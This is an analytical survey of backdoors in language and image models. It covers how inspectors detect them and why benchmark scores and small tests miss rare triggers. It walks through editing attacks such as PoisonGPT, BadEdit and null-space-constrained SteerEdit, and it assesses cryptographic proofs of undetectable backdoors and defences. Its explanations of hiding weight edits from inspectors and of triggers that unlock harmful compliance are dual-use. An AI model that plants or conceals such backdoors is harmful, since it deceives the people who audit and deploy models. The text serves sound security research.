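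Outputs can also change without any tampering. In the same measurements, rounding weights to 4 bits gave a median KL divergence of 0.108, and Dutta and colleagues also found many changed answers in clean 4-bit copies. Comparing a suspect 4-bit file with the full-precision original would therefore reveal many differences, most of them from rounding. The side effects of a backdoor could easily go unnoticed among them unless the inspector first quantizes the original in the same way.

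Averages also barely reflect the trigger's effect. Total variation can't exceed 1 for any single prediction, so if one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, even a complete change of answer on that prompt adds only 0.0001 to the average across prompts. Ranking the inputs by how much the two models differ is more likely to expose the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses a form of anchoring defensively, to detect hidden behaviour. The auditor trains a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, including the effects of honest fine-tuning, but not the hidden behaviour, because the harmless prompts never trigger it. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and examines the prompts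 on which the models still differ most.

One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested had 7 billion weights and quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ordinary prompts, and a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. An auditor could therefore find the trigger's subject without knowing the trigger. The test was easier than a real audit because they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. When they also trained a suspect model to stay close to the trusted one, its backdoor worked less than half the time, though they tried this with only one backdoor.

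The detector is less useful against a meaningless trigger such as "cf", because no related subjects could reveal it. In one model whose trigger was a fixed marker, prompts containing the marker stood out by about 15 standard deviations, but an auditor would see this only if the test prompts included that exact marker.

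## Edited language models whose benchmark scores do not move

Comparing a suspect model with the clean original on each input requires access to both models. Most people who choose a large language model look at its benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually its average over all items. An attacker can plant a backdoor by directly editing a small part of the weights, and some of these edits leave benchmark scores almost unchanged.

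### What a benchmark samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so the score estimates the model's average performance over that population. A rare trigger barely affects this score, just as it barely affects the average difference between two models' outputs.

If the trigger appears in one of 100,000 test items and the backdoored model fails that item, its score falls by 0.001 percentage points. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000), or about 0.13 points, more than a hundred times the backdoor's effect. A larger benchmark would reduce this noise, but the expected drop would still be 0.001 points.

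Real benchmarks are much smaller, so a rare trigger probably won't appear in them. Miller lists 5,000 questions for MATH, a mathematics test, and 164 for HumanEval, a programming test. If each item has a one in 100,000 chance of containing the trigger, the trigger has about a 5% chance of appearing in MATH and a 0.16% chance of appearing in HumanEval. An attacker may not have to rely on chance, because some leaderboards publish their test data. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 of the 15 benchmark-based leaderboards it examined do so.

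### PoisonGPT, an altered fact without a trigger

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, uploaded an edited language model to Hugging Face. *PoisonGPT* describes how they altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. The account they used was named "EleuterAI", without the "h".

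Huynh and Hardouin then compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, and found that the models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They conclude that the two perform equally well and that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit.

This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. ToxiGen is the only benchmark they report, and a test of hateful language would not detect a false answer about the moon landing. PoisonGPT also had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. Everyone who asked the question could get the false answer, and an inspector who thought to ask it would have found the edit immediately. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) described the upload as a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Mithril Security was developing a tool to prove where a model came from.

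The edit would have been obvious to anyone who compared the file with EleutherAI's original. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single weight matrix, and the difference between the old and new matrices has rank one, which means that every row of it is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a difference. The difference may even reveal what the editor changed. Sun, Luo and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, use the low-rank structure of model edits to recover the edited data from the weights.

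### How BadEdit plants a backdoor

ROME belongs to a family of methods that treat the feed-forward block in each layer of a language model as a memory. The block turns the model's internal state into a long vector k, called the key, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get an output v = Wk, called the value. For the phrase "the CEO of Apple", the key represents the phrase and the value leads the model towards "Tim Cook". Changing W so that the same key produces a different value changes the fact the model recalls.

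Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted this method to backdoors. The keys now represent a trigger, by default the rare string "tq", and the values lead to the attacker's chosen answer. A fact can have a single key, but a trigger has to work in any sentence, and its key varies with the text around it. The attack therefore uses several keys. Let K and V be keys and values that the model has already learned, and K′ and V′ those for the trigger. The attacker wants a weight change Δ that minimises

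‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K′ − V′‖.

The first term preserves the model's existing knowledge and the second plants the backdoor. Li and colleagues changed one matrix in each of three consecutive layers, about 31 million of the 1.5 billion weights in GPT2-XL and 200 million of the 6 billion in GPT-J. The attack needed only 15 example texts.

### BadEdit's benchmark scores

These are the scores before and after the edit. SST-2 is the film-review task from earlier experiments, and AG News sorts news stories into four topics. ZsRE tests factual knowledge, and CoQA tests question answering in a conversation about a passage. The attacker targeted only SST-2 and AG News.

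| Test | GPT2-XL before (%) | GPT2-XL after (%) | GPT-J before (%) | GPT-J after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, with examples in the prompt | 86.12 | 86.08 | 92.66 | 92.55 |
| AG News, no examples | 51.88 | 52.22 | 61.48 | 62.53 |
| AG News, with examples | 61.23 | 60.91 | 68.90 | 68.87 |
| ZsRE | 34.10 | 34.09 | 38.88 | 38.57 |
| CoQA, exact match | 44.50 | 44.30 | 55.60 | 55.50 |

On SST-2, GPT-J classifies one fewer sentence correctly out of 872. The largest change in the table is a gain of about one point. Nobody would suspect a backdoor from changes this small, even with the clean model's scores for comparison.

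Ordinary poisoned training did much more damage. With the full SST-2 training set of 67,349 sentences, BadNet reduced GPT-J's CoQA score from 55.6% to 40.2%, and logit anchoring reduced it to 44.1%. Li and colleagues also compared the methods with only 15 examples each, but this comparison is less informative. Training all the weights on 15 texts probably overfits, as they acknowledge, and some of the resulting SST-2 scores exactly match those of a model that gives every sentence the same label.

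Li and colleagues came closest to checking instance-wise consistency when they asked the models a set of opinion questions before and after the edit. The replies had an average similarity of 97.8% for GPT2-XL and 95.6% for GPT-J, and their sentiment changed in 0.6% and 1.9% of cases, respectively. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the replies were generated with some randomness and the paper gives no figure for two runs of the same clean model.

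The edit was slightly easier to notice in three larger models, Falcon-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Accuracy fell by 1.1% to 3.2% on a test of factual statements and by 0.6% to 1.6% on SST-2, but hardly changed on AG News.

Li and colleagues also tried common words as triggers on GPT2-XL. The word "beautiful" still worked on 92% of SST-2 inputs, but it would also set off the backdoor on many ordinary film reviews and probably lower the benchmark score.

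### What remains of BadEdit after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the edited models on the full clean training set for each task. The table shows attack success on triggered inputs.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Logit anchoring, after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 29.26 |
| GPT2-XL, AG News | 99.95 | 99.91 | 34.71 |
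| GPT-J, SST-2 | 100 | 89.34 | 43.71 |
| GPT-J, AG News | 100 | 85.13 | 17.96 |

Clean models gave the attacker's answer on at most 0.13% of triggered inputs after the same fine-tuning, so almost all of the attack's success comes from the backdoor. The backdoor persisted less well in the larger model, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The anchored models started from weaker backdoors trained on only 15 examples, so the last column is a poor guide to how well backdoors generally persist in anchored models.

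All of these results use a learning rate of 2e-5, so it is still unknown whether BadEdit persists at the higher rates that weakened RIPPLe. General instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow many kinds of request, left the success rate of the attack on factual statements at 99.85% in GPT-J and cut that of the attack on opinions from 96.92% to 84.39%.

Attack success also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues changed the negative label in GPT-J's SST-2 prompt from "Negative" to "Bad", attack success fell from 100% to 58%. The backdoor may therefore be much less reliable when a user words the task differently from the attacker, even if the user does nothing to remove it.

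An inspector who subtracts the original weights from the edited ones would find changes in only three matrices. The edit uses 15 texts and their triggered copies, so the change in each matrix has a rank of at most 30, compared with a possible 4,096 for a matrix of that size in GPT-J. Some harmless adapters also make low-rank changes, but usually across many more layers. Fine-tuning all the weights would hide this pattern among other changes.

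### Null-space constraints

BadEdit's objective penalizes changes to existing knowledge but does not forbid them. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a stricter condition. Its attack, SteerEdit, makes a chat model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, and restricts the weight change to directions that clean inputs do not use.

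If k is the activation that enters a weight matrix W, changing the matrix by Δ changes the output from Wk to Wk + Δk, so the output stays the same whenever Δk = 0. Suppose an activation has two numbers and every clean activation is a multiple of (1, 2). If Δ is the single row (0.2, −0.1), the added output for (1, 2) is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0, and it is also zero for every multiple, such as (0.5, 1). If the trigger produces the activation (3, 1), the added output is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5.

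The null space of the weight change Δ is the set of vectors it maps to zero, and the constraint requires all clean activations to lie in it. Doubling Δ would double its effect on the trigger and still add nothing to the clean outputs. Unlike a norm bound, the constraint therefore limits the direction of Δ rather than its size. Replacing the embedding row of a word that never appears in clean text works on the same principle.

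The example also shows two limits. A new clean input with the activation (1.1, 2) would get an added output of 0.02, so the guarantee covers only the inputs the attacker took into account and others whose activations lie along the same directions. And if clean activations included both (1, 2) and (1, 0), only Δ = 0 would give zero for both, so the attacker couldn't add a backdoor. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so a suitable nonzero Δ usually exists.

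Yin and colleagues tested three chat models on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with a reference model's; TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | AlpacaEval, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 14.0, 13.8 | 47.6, 47.5 | 22.7, 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2, 32.1 | 52.2, 52.2 | 74.6, 74.0 |
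| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6, 31.0 | 62.4, 62.2 | 84.8, 82.0 |

They describe the results as nearly identical to those of the unmodified models. That is fair for any one score, but eight of the nine fell and the other did not change. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all eight would fall by chance about once in 256 attempts, so the edit probably lowers performance slightly.

An inspector with only one of these scores would still struggle to prove a drop. The biggest drop is 2.8 points, for Qwen on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no loss to a loss of 5.6 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, notes that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

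The constraint makes the attack much stealthier. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full attack got harmful answers to 53.5% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, when the trigger was present and 2.3% when it was absent. When Yin and colleagues removed the constraint, the rate with the trigger rose 12 points to 65.5%, but the rate without the trigger rose to 63.7%, so the trigger made almost no difference. The model also kept on average only 61.2% of its scores on the three clean tasks, compared with 98.6% with the constraint.

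Even with the constraint, the edit sometimes changed the model's behaviour when the trigger was absent. On DNA, another set of requests that a model should refuse, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 25.4% of requests after the edit, up from 17.8%. An inspector who compared the original and edited models on this benchmark would have reason to look further. But for Llama-2-7b-chat the rate fell from 11.2% to 5.0%, so a rise in harmful answers without the trigger is not a reliable sign of this attack.

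Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate the clean activations from a finite set of prompts, and that ordinary inputs unlike those prompts may weaken the guarantee. Their set has 10,256 prompts with one recorded activation each, but the relevant matrix in Llama-3-8B takes 14,336 numbers as input. At least 4,080 directions would therefore look unused whatever the prompts were, and other text may well use some of them. The method also treats directions that the prompts use only slightly as unused, so the cancellation is approximate even on those prompts. An inspector could look for differences in behavior by comparing the edited and original models on text that such a set probably leaves out, such as rare languages or unusual file formats.

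The main experiments do not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, which could change both the edited weights and the activations that reach them. Like FAB's checkpoints, the models that Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built passed safety and honesty tests, then failed them after a single training step on harmless data.

### How little 100 questions can exclude

Small tests can miss changes in a model because they are too imprecise to detect them. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights released in August 2026. The model has a built-in memory, a large table of learned values from which it retrieves entries based on the words in the input. The attack changes 0.019% of the weights, all in the part that feeds retrieved values into the rest of the model. On 115 harmful requests from the HarmBench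 benchmark, the backdoored model gave harmful answers to 47.8% with the trigger and 0.9% without it.

Fogel and colleagues tested normal performance on 100 factual questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The clean model answered 87% correctly, and a second backdoored copy, trained on a different set of harmful requests, answered 84%. The researchers attribute the difference to sampling noise and conclude that ordinary performance is largely preserved.

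The difference may well be noise, but the test can't rule out a serious loss. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.050,

or 5.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −6.8 to 12.8 points. The backdoored model could be almost 7 points better than the clean one or almost 13 points worse. A test of this size would need a true loss of about 16 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

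The clean model has no backdoor, yet its score rose from 87% to 90% when Fogel and colleagues added the meaningless trigger string to the questions. This rise gives an indication of the noise in the scores, and it is as large as the gap between the two models without the trigger.

Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. If the backdoored model lost three correct answers and gained none, the interval would be about −0.4 to 6.4 points. If the model lost eight and gained five, the interval would be about −4 to 10 points. Fogel and colleagues don't report how often the two models agreed, so nobody can calculate the paired interval from the published scores.

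The true interval may also be wider than these calculations suggest, because SQuAD has several questions about each passage and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading test. The effect on 100 questions depends on how many of them share a passage.

### How many questions a comparison needs

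Miller gives a formula for planning a paired test. To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω² / δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the difference in scores from one question to the next. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and δ is 0.03, which gives 969 questions. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a loss one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many questions.

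The next table applies the formula to a clean model that scores 87%. The paired column assumes that one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of questions. The unpaired column treats the scores as independent and gives the number of questions for each model.

| True loss (points) | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 430 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 3,900 | 18,000 |
| 0.1 | 390,000 | 1.8 million |
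| 0.001 | 3.9 billion | 18 billion |

An inspector who can run both models can detect a three-point loss with many existing benchmarks, but no benchmark can detect a loss of 0.001 points, the size of the effect in the opening example.

A comparison can also miss a difference that exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which the tester fixes before seeing the results. An inspector might decide that a loss of up to two points is acceptable and then count the models as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores lies between −2 and 2. The SQuAD comparison would fail this test even with bounds of five points. The paper also cites research that found standard errors in typical language model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small, so many published claims of unchanged performance may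 rest on intervals that are too narrow.

Even showing that an edited model performs the same as the original on clean questions would not rule out a backdoor. Once the trigger was known, 115 requests were enough to expose the backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so an inspector gains more from finding likely triggers than from adding ordinary questions.

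## Backdoors proved undetectable

The attacks described so far have been shown to be stealthy only by experiment. They passed the tests tried on them, but a better test may catch them. Some cryptographers have looked for backdoors that no efficient test can find, including tests not yet invented. They have proofs of undetectability for several kinds of network, but each proof has conditions that matter a great deal to someone judging a checkpoint.

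### The distinguishing game

The proofs use a game between a challenger and a tester. The challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to hand over a clean model or a backdoored one. The tester knows how the attack works but not the attacker's secret key, and has to say which kind of model it is. If the tester is right with probability p, the tester's advantage is

|2p − 1|.

A tester who guesses is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while a perfect tester has an advantage of 1. A tester who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. The formula takes the absolute value because a tester who is right only 44% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 56% of the time.

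The advantage also equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A scanner that flags 40% of backdoored models and 28% of clean ones correctly classifies (40% + 72%) / 2 = 56% of the models in the game, and 40% − 28% again gives 0.12. Such a scanner would be of little use in practice, because if one checkpoint in 1,000 were poisoned, only about one in 700 of the checkpoints it flagged would be poisoned.

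Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first precise definitions of undetectability based on this kind of game in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They call a backdoor undetectable if, as the problem grows, every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero faster than one divided by any fixed power of the problem's size. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box undetectability also covers testers who have all the weights.

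Both properties depend on what counts as a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the output of a particular honest training algorithm, so a proof for one algorithm does not apply to another.

### Digital signatures and random weights

In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could hide a mechanism in the model that approves any application with certain small changes, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell applicants advice on what to change.

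Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor. They assume only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography requires the same assumption. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. Nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so accuracy tests, input-by-input comparisons and searches for triggers all fail to detect the backdoor.

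This result matters most for models that users can reach only over the internet. It gives an attacker less protection in a downloaded checkpoint, because the signature check is part of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor.

The white-box proofs cover only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker tampers only with the random weights and leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged.

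One of these networks uses cosine functions, a design called random Fourier features. Telling its tampered weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid of points. Cryptographers rely on these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves detecting a faint pattern in only a few coordinates of random data.

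Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This conclusion is much broader than their white-box result, which covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, a kind few people download. They call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

The white-box backdoors also have weaknesses as attacks. The key in the cosine version is a fixed pattern added to an input, so anyone who sees the same input with and without it can recover the key by subtraction and reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more basic problem with this version, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, so the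 backdoor gives its owner little extra power.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary numerical software. They found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests, but did not try to reproduce the hardness argument behind the guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result on persistence for signature backdoors. The user's data contain no valid signatures, so fine-tuning has no examples that would weaken the hidden mechanism, much as it rarely updates the embedding row of a word that is missing from the data. They also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of every loss is zero. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing. Doing this to a whole checkpoint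 would probably reveal the tampering, because a user would soon notice that the model could not learn, and an inspector could detect the problem with a single training step.

### The original model plus random noise

This kind of proof is difficult for pretrained models because nobody can write down the distribution of an ordinary trained network's weights. There is therefore no obvious class of clean models to compare with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines one by adding random noise to some of the weights of a single clean pretrained image classifier. If the noise is small enough, the noisy copies give practically the same answers as the original and so have no backdoor either.

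In the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, a backdoored model has the same kind of noise as a noisy clean model, plus a faint pattern along a secret direction. The direction is sparse, meaning it involves only a few of the many coordinates. They prove that telling the two models apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

An example shows why this might be hard. A cloud of random points with 512 coordinates each is either equally wide in every direction or slightly wider in one direction that combines 22 of the coordinates. Someone who knows the direction can immediately measure the width along it, but someone who doesn't has about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of 22 coordinates to consider. There could be a shortcut that avoids checking them all, but researchers believe no efficient one exists when the extra width is small enough. The evidence comes from a link to planted clique, the problem of determining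 whether a random network contains a hidden group whose members are all connected to one another.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for signature backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues prove that a tester's advantage goes to zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast, so the theorem doesn't bound the advantage for a network of any particular size. They also note that known algorithms for sparse PCA are too slow to count as efficient but fast enough to rule out a guarantee of the usual cryptographic strength.

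They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The models were a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. These are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset and model | Clean model's accuracy (%) | Backdoored model's accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
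| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, small network | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, small network | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
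| GTSRB, transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images in all three CIFAR-10 models, but on as few as 60.8% elsewhere. Its success rate on traffic signs varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. Some of the success is not due to the backdoor, since the clean small network on SVHN already put 28.6% of triggered images in the attacker's class.

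Fine-tuning has very uneven effects on backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues trained only the last, fully connected layers, for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. Backdoor persistence was almost complete in two of the CIFAR-10 models but only 4% in the ResNet-18 on SVHN. Clean accuracy recovered much more reliably. After one pass, it had risen from 85.2% to 92.9% in the same ResNet-18, close to the clean model's 94.3%. A user who sees accuracy return to normal may wrongly conclude that the model is now safe.

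The attack changes only the fully connected layers. Users who adapt an image model to a new task often keep the earlier layers and train a new output part. Anyone who replaces all the fully connected layers unknowingly removes the backdoor.

### Three detectors and a simpler test

Choudhary and colleagues ran three existing detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger on ten backdoored models and ten noisy clean ones in each of the nine settings. The mean advantage was 0.12, with 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN.

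These averages can be above zero by chance, because a difference in either direction counts as a positive advantage. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged about a third of all models at random would show an average advantage of around 0.16. Neural Cleanse fits this pattern, since it flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. FeatureRE flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine settings, so its failure there provides little information about this particular attack.

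UNICORN may have done slightly better than chance. It flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 clean ones, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in 40. This result is only suggestive because it is the best of three detectors. Even if the difference is real, a scanner that misses about two-thirds of backdoored models would not help an inspector much.

Measuring accuracy works far better in several settings. The noisy clean models score within 0.2 points of the originals. Choudhary and colleagues report that the backdoored models lose roughly 1.5 to 8 points of accuracy, but the averages in the table range from 0.2 to 9.1. On CIFAR-10, clean ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and backdoored ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a tester who calls every model below 85%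 backdoored would be right about 97% of the time, an advantage of about 0.94.

This result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns ever wider layers and these networks have a fixed width. But measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and an undetectable backdoor has to leave accuracy almost unchanged, so the proof is a poor guide to how well the backdoors in these ResNet-18 models are hidden. The backdoor in the CIFAR-10 transformer is much better hidden, lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points, or about 20 images in 10,000, while its trigger almost always works.

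The accuracy test is less help with a supposedly new model, because the attacker can simply state the lower figure.

### Who chooses the clean models

An inspector who has the original file can detect that a copy was altered, even without finding the backdoor. In the game, the tester must distinguish between two altered copies of the original. Subtracting the original weights reveals noise in both, and the theorem implies only that the inspector cannot efficiently tell whether the noise contains a pattern. But an honest publisher rarely has a reason to add random noise to selected parts of a finished model, so the inspector can reject both copies. A checksum would lead to the same decision.

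Choudhary and colleagues defend their choice of clean models by arguing that a sound detector must give the same result for any two models that behave identically. The noisy copies behave like the original, so flagging them would be a false alarm. In their measurements, the behavior is nearly identical, as the noisy copies and the originals agree on 97.17% to 99.97% of images, depending on the setting.

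The argument is convincing for a platform that wants to accuse an uploader of planting a backdoor, but less so for a user choosing a checkpoint, who loses little by rejecting a harmless copy that somebody altered for no stated reason. The theorem also does not establish whether a noisy model can be distinguished from an ordinary trained one. An inspector without the original might notice the noise itself, for instance if some columns of a weight matrix look much more random than their neighbours.

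Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their clean models come from an ordinary training algorithm, but few people use the kinds of networks they study. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers larger neural networks and language models but has the same difficulty in a more extreme form. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique is still far from practical, and even the honest models in that construction have to contain scrambled circuits. A user who found such a circuit in a downloaded checkpoint would have good reason to question its purpose.

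### Security against unlimited computing power

All the guarantees so far would fail if someone found a fast algorithm for the underlying problem. Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability, a stronger property that limits even a tester with unlimited computing power. They bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models across all weights. This distance equals the largest advantage any tester can have in telling them apart.

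The proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a bell curve. It turns n input values into a smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they can't map two very different internal states to nearly the same output.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

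Ordinary classifiers fail the distance condition because reducing hundreds of internal values to ten class scores merges many different states. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the attack on an embedding model, which turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists.

With this backdoor, the attacker can add a secret pattern that changes an input a great deal but leaves the model's output almost the same, whereas the backdoors in the other attacks produce a label the attacker has chosen. This could help someone get an altered image past a system that compares embeddings. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the secret can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. A publisher could also use the pattern to prove ownership of a model, since checking it takes only two queries.

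If the first layer reduces n inputs to m values, a tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 inputs and 100 values, the bound is 0.1, so even a perfect tester would be right only about 55% of the time. But the clothing model reduces 784 pixels to 256 values, which gives a bound of 0.57 and offers the attacker little assurance. Bogdanov and colleagues leave an exact estimate for such sizes to future work. They also prove that an efficient tester can achieve an advantage of roughly this order, so a better proof could not lower the bound by much.

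Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor's power separately, on single layers with 100 inputs. With ten output values, the secret pattern produced an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms without the secret got down to 0.03, which is more than a hundred million times larger. The statistical guarantee no longer applies to backdoors this strong. They think it plausible that only inefficient tests could detect such backdoors, but they have not proved it.

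### Defences that do not depend on detection

The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, like the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, require the attacker to control the random numbers used in training. A customer who commissions a model could supply these numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company training it used them and ran the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The customer must also know which algorithm to ask for.

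Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't supply the random numbers. But the publisher could generate any frozen random layer from a public value that nobody could choose, so that others could regenerate the layer and check that it matches. This would not help against Choudhary's attack, which alters the weights after training.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence in which the user runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, averaging removes most of its effect, even if the user doesn't know there is a backdoor. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input more. Choudhary and colleagues likewise recommend putting more effort into defences that neutralise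 backdoors without finding them.

### Backdoors that enter through labels

Most backdoors in practice come from training on poisoned examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that these backdoors cannot have one kind of cryptographic protection: a rule for recognising triggers that nobody but the attacker can reconstruct, even with the weights and plenty of examples of triggered and ordinary inputs.

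If the attacker's rule reaches the model only through the labels of m training examples, and the trained model recognises new triggers correctly, then the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training fails. A secret key doesn't change this, because the key influences the model only through the same labels, unless the attacker puts it in the input, where the defender can read it.

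Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples.

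The result also held for three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of word choice. The attackers' accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defenders' from 80% to 88%. These attacks apparently evade only particular detectors, and their stealth gives no protection against someone with enough examples.

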